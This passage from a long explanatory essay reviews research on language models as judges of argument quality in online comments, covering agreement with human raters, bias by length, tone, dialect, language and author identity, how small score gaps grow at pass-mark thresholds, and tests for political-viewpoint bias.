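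Such predictions save a lot of work, because a thread of 1,317 comments contains 866,586 possible pairs, far too many to judge each time someone posts. They rely on the assumption that all comments lie on one scale, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C. In IBM's data, this held for 96.2% of the 892 triplets that Toledo and colleagues could check. Because the scores are relative, a site can use them to find the strongest comments in a thread, but a pass mark needs some outside reference, since even the best comment in a thread may be poor.

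In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (May 2026), Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin tested this approach on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models compared 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments, judging cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness separately. For each judgement, a model could choose either argument or a tie. The researchers ran every comparison three times and took the majority answer.

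The best model, Meta's Llama-70B with three example comparisons in its prompt, gave the same answer as the human rater on 52.9% of pairs. Random answers matched on 35.8%, and always choosing the first argument matched on 46% to 48%, depending on the dimension. So the best model was only five to seven percentage points better than a rule that ignores the text. Ocampo and colleagues also report a κ of 0.493, which they call moderate. But random answers got 0.29 on their version of κ, when they should get about 0, so the 0.493 isn't comparable with κ figures from other studies.

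The rankings matched human judgement better than the individual choices did. After Bradley-Terry fitting, Llama-70B's ranking correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with 0.12 for always choosing the first argument. Combining many weak judgements seems to produce a rough but useful ranking, which might be enough for sorting a long thread but not for deciding to remove a particular comment. Two other models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, tended to choose the second argument, and their rankings had almost no relation to the human one. Running each pair in both orders would expose this bias but double the number of comparisons.

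Two features of the test make the best model's result hard to interpret. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. If two people would agree on 60% of pairs, the model's 52.9% is close to human performance. Also, the models tested were mostly from 2023 and 2024, well behind the best ones available when the study appeared.

### Accuracy on different qualities

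Social media comments are messier than debate arguments. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) compared how well several open-weight models detect Type I qualities, such as rationality and civility, and Type II qualities, such as emotion, storytelling and humour. They then applied the model with the best balance of accuracy, size and efficiency to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. They conclude that language models can reliably detect even Type II qualities, which are hard to detect because they are rare and often depend on hints and context.

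Public speakers in these debates were mostly civil, rational and constructive, and appealed to the common good. Other users joked more, expressed more negative emotion and were more often uncivil, but they responded to each other more. A gate built on Type I qualities would tend to promote people who already have a public platform, unless it weighted responsiveness heavily.

This comparison can be accurate even if some scores are wrong, because errors can cancel out across 64,000 comments, provided the model makes them equally often for both groups. Frey and colleagues propose using the scores to find debates that need counterspeech and to track the effects of moderation over time. Errors matter less for both uses than for a decision to block one person's comment.

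Accuracy also depends heavily on which quality is being measured. In *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 automated measures on 3,862 hand-coded YouTube and Twitter comments on American television news. The table gives figures from the study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*. The F1 scores measure how well the comments with each quality were identified.

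| Quality | Agreement between human coders (α) | F1, Llama 3.1 70B | F1, GPT-4o | F1, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Interactivity (responding to another user) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Rationality (reasons, background or evidence) | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

All three models did worst on rationality, the quality closest to good argument, and so did the human coders. GPT-4o's accuracy on rationality was 85%, barely above the 82% a model would get by always answering no. It found only 19% of the comments the coders considered rational, so a site using it to highlight reasoned comments would have missed about four out of five.

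The wording of the prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of model. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 found 36% of the rational comments, and 66% of its picks were correct. With long prompts that followed the human coders' instructions almost word for word, it found 93%, but only 32% of its picks were correct. It labelled about 300 of 3,089 comments as rational with the short prompt and about 1,600 with the long ones. Both kinds of prompt were meant to identify the same thing, so a site's staff might not think of rewording one as a change of policy.

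### When the raters disagree

Whether a model that matches its raters has learned about argument quality depends on why the raters disagree with each other.

Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Learning From Revisions*, built a large set of paired claims from Kialo, a debate site where users suggest edits to each other's claims and moderators approve them. Each pair contains an earlier and a later version of the same claim. Two of the researchers checked 315 pairs and found that the edit had improved the claim in 93% of them. Their agreement was κ = 0.75, which may be high partly because they shared the hypothesis that edits help. They also had less to disagree about, since most edits fixed the grammar, clarified the wording or added a link.

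| What people judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Specific features of German comments, on average | α 0.83 | Behrendt and colleagues |
| Whether an edit improved a claim | κ 0.75 | Skitalinskaya and colleagues |
| Which of two arguments most people would prefer | κ 0.42 | Toledo and colleagues |
| Fifteen dimensions of argument quality (experts) | α 0.40 | Mirzakhmedova and colleagues |
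| Whether a comment is rational | α 0.23 | Stolwijk and colleagues |
| Whether to recommend an argument | κ 0.10 | Toledo and colleagues |

These figures come from different materials and measures, so small gaps between them mean little. Trained people seem to agree quite well on whether a comment contains a justification, but much less on whether an argument is good. Training and clear instructions explain some of this difference, but training probably can't remove all of the disagreement, because people start with different beliefs and care about different parts of a problem. For example, a rater worried about council tax and one worried about children's reading may score the homework comment differently even if both read it carefully.

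Averaging raters' scores reduces the effect of random disagreement. When Toledo and colleagues split the raters of each argument into two groups of at least seven, the groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.53, far better than the κ of 0.1 between individuals would suggest. Adding raters makes the average more stable, but a stable average only shows that a similar crowd would give similar scores.

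Averaging also hides disagreement that isn't random. If ten people rate the homework comment, and the five who are parents all find it constructive but nobody else does, it gets 0.5. A bland comment that splits the raters evenly at random gets the same score. A model trained on the averages learns to treat the two comments alike, even though an identifiable group of readers strongly values one of them.

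Examples like this are a reason to keep disagreement in the data. Developers can store every rating with some information about who gave it, then train a model to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. A site could then send divisive comments to a moderator and automate only the clear cases. It could also check which raters' preferences its gate reflects. The main objections are practical. This approach requires more raters per comment and personal details about them, and some of the recorded disagreement will come from careless rating. The site must also decide what to do with a comment that parents like and others don't. I think that last point favours keeping the data, because using the majority vote also makes that decision but hides the disagreement behind it.

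By contrast, most of the studies above removed disagreement. AQuA's majority vote gives the same label to a 5–4 split among nine crowdworkers as to a unanimous verdict. IBM dropped over a third of its pairs before training. Where Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had more than three student ratings for a post, they kept the three that agreed best. Each choice is defensible for research, but together they make scoring look more settled than it would be on a live site, where contested comments must be scored too.

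### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Even better models can't fully match human judgement where people disagree with each other. If two coders agree on 70% of comments, as they did for rationality in Stolwijk and colleagues' study, a model that matches one coder 70% of the time is doing as well as a second coder would. Higher agreement with that coder may just mean that the model has learned the coder's habits.

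Newer models could still be much better at scoring the parts people agree on, and Frey and colleagues' results suggest progress there. The evidence is less encouraging on the quality of reasons. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score 630 turns from AI-written debates on parts of the Discourse Quality Index. The models agreed well on whether a turn responded to an earlier point (κ 0.71) and on respect (0.66), less on appeals to the common good (0.43), and poorly on the level of justification (0.27). Agreement between two models doesn't show that either matches people, because they could share the same mistakes. But when they disagree as much as they did on justification, at least one must differ from what a human coder would decide.

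OpenAI's GPT-6-sol generated the debates and also scored them. It gave the turns an average of 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the other two models gave them 1.95. Because GPT-6-sol scored only its own debates, it may give high scores to any debate, not just its own. With a pass mark of 2.5, a typical turn would pass if GPT-6-sol scored it and fail if the other two models did.

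## Tests for bias by length, style and dialect

If a model scores every comment 0.8 points too high, a site can largely correct for this by raising its pass mark. A higher pass mark doesn't help if the model scores only some writers too low, such as people who tell stories or write in a certain dialect. Researchers look for this kind of error mainly with matched-pair tests.

### How a matched-pair test works

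A matched-pair test compares the scores of two versions of the same argument. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a formal definition of the bias it looks for. If T is a change that preserves a text's facts and logic, and s(x) is the judge's score for text x, an unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where E stands for the average. Any consistent difference between the two sides is a bias. Sociolinguists had a version of this test decades before language models existed. They played people recordings in different dialects or languages and asked what the speakers were like, a method they called the matched guise.

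The average score difference between dialects can be zero even when dialect changes individual scores. If one comment scores 0.2 lower in African American English than in standard English and another scores 0.2 higher, the two differences cancel out. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the average size of the difference regardless of its direction, which would be 0.2 in this example.

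Language models also change their answers by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, account for this by sending each original prompt twice. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after an edit and 9% when it gets the same prompt again, they attribute only the extra 3 percentage points to the edit.

The hardest part of these tests is changing only one feature of the text. Many dialect studies use a set of 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowdworkers rewrote in standard English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that researchers shouldn't use these pairs for matched-guise tests. The crowdworkers were told to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and write out acronyms, so the rewrites are more formal as well as in a different dialect.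 They were also supposed to keep nearly all the swearing, but in over 10% of pairs the original has more swear words than the rewrite. A model that scores the originals lower may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

Translation can also shift a text's meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) controls for this by translating each post out of African American English and back, then comparing a model's labels for the original and the retranslated version. If the labels match, translation errors probably don't explain the model's answers. Among posts that passed this check, six models still labeled the sentiment of the standard English version differently in 13% to 48% of cases. Sentiment is only about whether a post is positive or negative, but the result suggests that dialect itself affects how models read a text.

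### Length

Length has long been a good predictor of how highly people rate an argument. Wachsmuth and colleagues call this predictive power "questionable" in their 2024 survey. IBM's 36-word limit on arguments avoided length bias, as Wachsmuth and Werner note, but also prevented deeper reasoning.

A comment with three reasons is usually longer than a comment with one, and often better, so the correlation between length and score alone doesn't prove bias. To separate length from substance, researchers add words that contribute nothing to the argument.

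Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had eight language models pick the better of two AI-written answers and measured how much adding a fixed piece of harmless filler swayed their verdicts. The padding bias was 0.547 for the weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B also did worse than chance on a benchmark designed to mislead judges, picking the better answer only 46% of the time. A site that uses a good current model should therefore expect a much smaller padding bias, though not zero, although the results may not carry over from AI answers to comments.

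The newest models may have the opposite bias. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers and found that all five of the 2026 language models they tested switched to the other answer more often than chance would explain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had favored padding. Every model had instructions to ignore length.

Whether a scorer should penalize padding depends on the site. In a thread of a thousand comments, most readers would prefer the short version. But people who aren't used to writing often repeat themselves or take a while to reach the point, and their reasons may be just as good.

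*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) uses "length bias" in another sense, to mean lower accuracy on longer arguments. It compares four models' rankings of the arguments in 19 online debates from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against, with the rankings of a formal method that scores each argument by which others support or attack it. With a plain instruction, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.26 and 0.11 for the next two quarters, and 0.24 for the longest. The lower correlations don't necessarily mean that the models favored or penalized longer arguments.

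Lower accuracy for some kinds of comment can also be unfair, even if average scores are the same. If a gate scores short comments accurately and long ones almost at random, good long comments are less likely to pass than good short ones, and poor long comments are more likely to pass than they should be.

### Stories, hedging and emotional tone

People who rate arguments for quality seem to reward different styles from people deciding whether to change their minds. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) compared about 5,300 of IBM's rated arguments with 11,567 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. Storytelling and hedging (using words like "probably" or "I think") were associated with lower ratings in IBM's data but more deltas on ChangeMyView.

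The result for stories in IBM's data is uncertain. IBM had advised contributors to keep arguments impersonal, and the software Quensel and colleagues trained to detect stories found them in only 0.8% of arguments. The ChangeMyView result has more support. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed deltas for 963,253 comments and found that a story raised the odds of persuading someone by 86%, after allowing for comment length and differences between authors. If 5% of comments without stories earned a delta, about 9% of comments with stories would.

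These are correlations in human judgements, not matched-pair tests of software, but they show what software trained on those judgements would learn. A model trained on deltas would probably promote the homework comment from the library debate, unlike one trained on IBM's ratings. The IBM model would score impersonal arguments higher, a preference Young objected to, even though nobody had chosen it.

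Lukassen and colleagues tested for bias by emotional tone with matched pairs, using answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. They tested language models and typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, so they could appeal to a site with thousands of comments a day. When the better of two answers had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models, which were no less sensitive to it than the two models from 2024.

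The drop would probably be smaller in a comment section. The questions came from maths and science tests, where a fearful answer is strange, and the rewriting may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. Both answers in each pair also reached the correct result, so tone only had to outweigh a difference in clarity and coherence. Even so, a site shouldn't assume that tone has no effect on its gate in an argument about a library.

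### Dialect

No published study seems to have compared argument-quality scores for the same arguments in two dialects, so the evidence on dialect is indirect. It comes from models that score AI answers, rate the apparent character of a tweet or answer test questions.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a quality score. It studied 17 reward models, which AI developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The team took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted them into African American English with a set of grammar and spelling rules. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out the PIN in the original version, but did the reverse in the dialect version.

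All 17 models picked the better answer less often in African American English than in mainstream English, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Every model also gave mainstream versions of answers a higher average score than African American English versions of the same answers.

That second result didn't hold for pairs written by people. On 2,365 of these, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Neither set of pairs is ideal. Dialect speakers had rated the output of the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given it lower scores because it read strangely. Most of the human-written pairs are the tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticise. The extra swearing in the original African American English tweets should have lowered their scores,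 so it can't easily explain why nine models scored them higher. Perhaps some of the crowdworkers' mainstream rewrites were too stilted, such as one that ends, "I would request you that you stop".

The evidence for a loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence for a general preference for mainstream English, although both come from machine-generated text. Probably only some models have such a preference.

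Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate the writing in the same tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the standard English versions scored higher on the good traits and lower on the bad ones. The gaps were mostly small or moderate. Those for articulation and incoherence, the traits closest to clarity of argument, were among the largest.

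When the models rated both versions side by side, the gaps grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap was about 52% larger. This matters for sites that rank comments by comparing them in pairs, a method that otherwise seems more reliable than scoring each comment alone. But the tweets in the test differed in almost nothing except dialect, and a site would rarely compare two comments that say the same thing. When two comments make different arguments, the content might outweigh the dialect. Side-by-side rating also did not consistently widen the gaps in other versions of Meta's Llama model.

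Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in didn't eliminate the gaps, and in side-by-side ratings it widened them for two of the three models. A prompt that identifies a comment as African American English and asks the model to be fair could therefore increase the bias.

African American English differs from standard English both in who speaks it and in how much prestige it has. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate these two differences by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and offices, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". They gave ten models 260 statements in each of the four varieties and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use, such as "reliable" or "messy".

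All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst. Nigerian Standard English fared better than standard American English when the prompt was about screening tenants, but worse when it was about neighbours or roommates. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from identity, and the same writing can be judged better or worse depending on the role the prompt sets up. A gate that tells a model to act as "a strict newspaper editor" might treat dialects differently from one that asks for "a friendly neighbour". The statements were again based on the disputed tweets, and a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.

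Some of the gap may come from misunderstanding rather than prejudice. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions in several dialects. On questions that models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean and African American English. These figures overstate the effect, because a model that answered a question correctly by luck might get it wrong after any rewording. But a model that misreads a comment can't assess its reasons properly, even if it has no negative associations with the dialect.

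Bias can also enter through the people who rate the training data. Students whose writing follows African American English grammar lose more marks for errors on standardised tests, according to research that Harvey and colleagues cite. Toxicity filters provide further indirect evidence, as they are more likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, as Mire and colleagues recount. Many definitions of a constructive comment include politeness, so a quality score could have the same problem.

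This evidence makes some dialect bias in argument scores likely, but it doesn't show how large the bias is, and its size and even its direction may differ between models.

### Second-language writers and other languages

There is better evidence on second-language writers from automated essay grading. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used over 25,000 argumentative student essays, which are closer to comments than most test material. GPT-4o could guess with some success whether English was the student's first language. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

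One explanation is that the model treats writers differently once it has inferred their background. Another is that the essays whose writers' background it could identify were harder to score because they contained more unusual phrasing. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations with a matched-pair test, correcting the phrasing in half of the essays, leaving the reasons unchanged, and checking whether the errors shrank.

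On multilingual sites, the language of a comment can affect its score more than how well the writer knows that language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave language models the same content in several languages and found average scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, and French, Italian and Spanish were near the bottom, even though models have so much training text in English and other widely used European languages. Perhaps models detect fewer faults in languages they handle less well. A European institution that used one pass mark for every language would be stricter with French speakers than with Hebrew speakers.

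### Telling the model who the author is

Some sites show names or profiles next to comments, and a developer might pass these to the model along with the text. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh, 2025) tested whether stating a speaker's gender changes argument quality scores. The study used 2,184 arguments from calls in which managers at Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft answered analysts' questions. Three models scored each argument for strength, specificity, persuasiveness and objectivity. They then scored it twice more, first with a prompt that said the speaker was a woman and then with one that said the speaker was a man.

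Most scores stayed the same. The average change, counting rises and falls alike, was between 0.03 and 0.22 on scales of 0 to 2, or 0 to 1 for objectivity. Google's Gemma 2 changed more scores for men than for women, mainly upwards.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning gender, because the new prompts also contained a prejudiced sentence that the researchers had chosen for its power to provoke biased answers. Some scores would also have changed if the models had repeated the task with the same prompts. The study shows how these models respond to deliberate provocation, and a neutral mention of gender might have changed the scores less.

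Lukassen and colleagues used a better control when testing their typed decision models. They added a note giving the writer of one answer an identity, such as female, Muslim or refugee, and compared its effect with that of a note saying the writer was a software engineer. The identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one. This is reassuring about explicit labels, but the researchers warn that it doesn't show the models treat these groups fairly, because identity usually shows through names, dialect or topic. A site can avoid explicit labels by sending the model only the comment's text, but that doesn't remove the dialect.

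### How a small bias grows at a cut-off

Many of the gaps in these studies look small, but a threshold can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in outcomes. Suppose two groups of commenters argue equally well, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the model scores the second group's comments 0.3 too low. The difference is hard to see in individual comments, because a random comment from the second group still outscores a random one from the first about 42% of the time.

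If the site highlights every comment that scores high enough to be in the top 10% of the first group, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the first group's average and 1.58 above the second group's. If scores are normally distributed, only 5.7% of the second group's comments would be highlighted. The same calculation for other rules gives the following results.

| Rule, set on the first group | Cut-off | First group affected | Second group affected |
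|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the top 10% | 1.28 | 10% | 5.7% |
| Highlight the top 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Reject the bottom 10% | −1.28 | 10% | 16.3% |

A stricter rule for highlighting lowers the second group's relative chances, because a bell curve thins quickly at its ends. At the top 1%, members of the second group are less than half as likely to be chosen as members of the first. Real highlight sections can be even stricter, as on Saltz and colleagues' test page, which showed less than 1% of the comments.

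However, the bias affects more people through rejection. For every 1,000 comments from the second group, it keeps about 6 out of the top 1% but causes 63 extra rejections. Site operators concerned about fairness should probably check their rejection threshold first.

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the gap in argument scores between dialects. It also can't be taken directly from the effect sizes in studies like Kondapally and colleagues'. Those studies divide the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps, while the calculation above uses the standard deviation of the scores. If a dialect lowered every comment's score by between 0.04 and 0.06 points, the effect size calculated their way would be very large, but few comments would cross a threshold because of it.

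Irrelevant features also affect borderline cases most. In most of the tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran on typed decision models, 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence changed, compared with 3% of those given with more than 90%.

### Whether standard prose is part of quality

Editors might reply that none of this is bias, because clear, standard prose is part of what makes a comment good. They have a point, since Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy includes clarity and a comment that readers can't follow doesn't help them much. It is therefore reasonable for a gate to mark down garbled text.

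A comment can be clear without being in standard English. Dialects have their own grammar and vocabulary, and people who speak other varieties of English can often follow them easily. For example, "What my partner iPhone PIN?" is no harder to understand than the standard English version. Whether a comment in dialect is clear depends on who reads the site, and the site's operators could check by asking some readers to state its main point.

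Even if a dialect makes a comment harder to follow, that shouldn't affect its cogency score. Sunday being the library's busiest day is an equally good reason to keep it open that day, whatever dialect the comment is written in. If a model lowers its cogency score when only the dialect changes, it isn't measuring cogency properly. Clarity also can't explain why Kondapally and colleagues' models rated African American English tweets as less intelligent and less polite.

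A scorer can also be built so that polish has little effect on its scores. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that their company, Acuity Insights, uses to assess skills like teamwork and problem-solving. Students write short answers about a difficult situation, and the company doesn't want spelling or grammar to count. The software uses language models to detect specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to settle a conflict, then combines the results into a score from 1 to 5.

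Walsh and Ivan inserted random errors into 545 answers. The software's average score was 3.11 without errors and 2.98 with 30% of the characters changed, when people could barely read the text. Scores collapsed only when more than 35% had changed. Changing the answers' reading level also generally had little effect on scores.

Walsh and Ivan's result comes from a company testing its own product, and random typos aren't a dialect. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave poorer answers to prompts in less prestigious dialects, and that typos widened the gap. Still, Walsh and Ivan's result makes it hard to argue that a quality score has to reward polish. A site that chooses to reward it should do so openly, preferably with a separate score.

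### What reduces the bias

Yang and colleagues' results show that using a stronger model reduces the effect of padding, but it doesn't reliably reduce every bias. The 2026 models in Lukassen and colleagues' study were barely affected by the order of the answers, unlike the older ones, but they were still sensitive to tone. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same model helps very little. Yang and colleagues' weakest model tended to repeat its mistakes, so its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

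When Kondapally and colleagues told models to rate both dialects fairly, the gaps shrank in many cases, but the results varied from run to run and with the wording of the prompt. Examples seem to work better than instructions, at least for length, though nobody has shown that they work for dialect. Sanayei and colleagues gave their models three sample debates with step-by-step explanations of how the arguments related to each other. The correlation with the formal ranking rose to between 0.63 and 0.69 for arguments of every length, so the differences in accuracy almost disappeared.

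Developers can also retrain the model. Kondapally and colleagues trained one to give the African American English version of a tweet the same ratings it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for some others, and the results for side-by-side ratings were inconsistent. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had more success with twelve biases, which included length, tone, gender and race but not dialect. They trained judges on worse answers to which they had added appealing but irrelevant features, such as extra length or a confident tone. The training reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

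A more drastic option is to have a language model rewrite every comment in standard English and score only the rewrite, so that dialect could no longer affect the score directly. But the crowdworkers who rewrote the tweets sometimes dropped whole phrases along with the swearing, and a model might also drop part of an argument. Another option is to add points for writers of a disadvantaged dialect, but the site would need software to guess each writer's dialect, and it would treat people unequally whenever the guess was wrong.

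Sending borderline comments to a moderator is simpler, and it covers the cases where irrelevant features are most likely to change the verdict. It will still miss some errors, because an emotional tone changed even confident verdicts in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. Moderators may also share some of the model's biases.

Any site needs to test its own gate, with its own prompt and threshold. Speakers of the dialect should write the matched comments, and other speakers of it should check that the argument hasn't changed. Walsh and Ivan estimated that they needed at least 500 texts to measure an effect to within about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a few dozen pairs would probably miss a gap like the 0.3 in the example. The site would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or reworded the prompt.

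## Tests for bias by political viewpoint, and rankings that guarantee representation

Researchers can rewrite an argument in another dialect without changing its reasons, but reversing its side changes the reasons too. The first library comment says that Sunday is the busiest day and the only day most people with jobs can bring their children. Someone on the other side might write, "Close it. Sunday staff get time and a half, and the same money would keep the place open two evenings a week." If a model gives the first comment 0.8 and this one 0.6, the model may be biased towards Sunday opening, or the first comment may be a better argument.

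### Finding arguments of equal quality

One way to test a scorer for political bias is to use pairs of opposing arguments that people on both sides rate equally. Choosing these pairs requires knowing which side each rater is on, so it isn't enough to tell raters to set aside their own opinions, as IBM did for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019).

People tend to rate arguments for their own side higher, at least in some conditions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Americans rated arguments about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill. Participants favoured arguments for their own party's position only when they had read that the parties were polarised on the issue. A test for bias should therefore leave out party cues, recruit raters from both sides and keep every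 individual rating. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed existing datasets partly to find which include individual ratings and details about the raters.

Pate and colleagues gave the same arguments to ten language models and compared the models' ratings of the two sides' relative strength with people's. On oil drilling and the DREAM Act, the correlation was 0.23 to 0.52 for the seven models that gave enough answers. On a tax cut and an education bill, it never exceeded 0.18. However, where the original studies had split their results by party, the comparison used Democrats' ratings, so a poor match could mean that a model misjudges arguments or that it lacks a slant that Democrats have.

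*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a scorer for bias by viewpoint. The researchers collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to political controversies. Five models, including GPT-4o, wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side. A second copy of the same model then judged the answers, either by scoring each from 0 to 10 or by choosing a winner, with ties allowed. The researchers alternated the order of the two sides.

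When the models answered the questions themselves, they often said the matter was debatable, but they called far fewer ties when choosing between two answers. They were also less neutral on controversial questions when they scored each answer separately, though this was not true of every other kind of question.

This doesn't prove that the judges favoured a viewpoint, because the answers may have differed in quality. Also, only exact ties counted as neutral, so a judge that gave 8 to one side and 7 to the other at random would seem partisan. Radharapu and colleagues read the transcripts and thought that reasoning and presentation mattered more than stance. But in debates between models, a judge's rate of ties barely changed when different models supplied the arguments, so something other than the arguments seems to influence the verdict.

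Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a similar consistency in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions in every pairing, each arguing both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners. Across the 24 verdicts on each question, Haiku chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues suspect the judge's prior position played a large part. But some sides are easier to defend, and a fair judge would consistently choose those too.

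They got a different result when they asked about quality instead of who had won. Each model wrote arguments for and against the position it had preferred beforehand, and GPT-5-chat compared them. It tended to rate the arguments against the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant. The study didn't measure whether GPT-5-chat shared those positions, but if it shared most of them, it was giving higher marks to the side it would have rejected. So a model's lean may not affect its scores much when it is asked to rate a specific quality such as clarity.

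There is at least one sign of the opposite. In a pilot for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Claude seemed to rate essays as less persuasive the more they favoured Vladimir Putin. This is only a remark about a pilot, and the lower ratings may be accurate, since glowing essays about Putin may persuade fewer people. The study's questionnaire asks how satisfying the argument would be to someone who shares the writer's ideology. A site could try similar wording in its prompt, but a comment that satisfies people who already agree may be of little use to anyone else.

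### Changing the label instead of the argument

Another kind of test keeps the text the same and changes who it seems to come from. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an Austrian experiment in which human coders rated a statement more positively when it carried the Green party's name and more negatively when it carried the name of the far-right FPÖ. The names of centrist parties had no effect.

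*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models by having them rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 contested topics. Each model rated each text once with no author named and nine times with different attributions. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. All four models agreed less when the prompt attributed the text to "a person from China". The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner showed the largest drop, about 6% overall and 24% on international politics.

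The texts were identical, so the label must have caused the drop, and withholding it would avoid the problem. The study is less informative about opposing views. It measured agreement, not argument quality, and language models wrote all the texts, which may be why other models agreed with nearly everything.

*Poli-Bias* is perhaps the best example to follow for a viewpoint test. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law by harming another. They swapped the two countries, kept every other fact the same and compared how seven models analysed the two versions, using 5,600 pairs of prompts. Because any two long answers differ a little, they also swapped fictional countries, and real ones with no recent conflict, for comparison.

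On a scale of unequal treatment from 0 to 15, the models scored between 2.9 and 5.0 for countries in conflict or tension. Most of that was ordinary inconsistency, because scores for the control countries were only 0.5 to 2.1 points lower, but all seven models showed the difference. Hiding the countries' names from the model that judged the answers barely changed the scores, so the judging model's bias probably doesn't explain the result. Abboud and colleagues also counted declining to answer for only one of the two countries as unequal treatment, which is a sensible rule for testing gates too.

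To apply this design to comments, a researcher could swap two parties' names in the same complaint about council spending, then repeat the test with two invented parties. The test would detect bias triggered by the names, but not bias triggered by the argument itself. No published study seems to have scored opposing political arguments that both camps had rated as equally good, so it isn't known whether current LLM judges treat such arguments equally.

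### Why a model's own politics doesn't settle the question

Far more studies measure the political positions that models express. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, justices and voters by asking the models to vote on bills, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. Many models seemed moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. If a model's scores for arguments followed its positions, a test that averaged across topics could find no bias even though the model was unfair on most of them.

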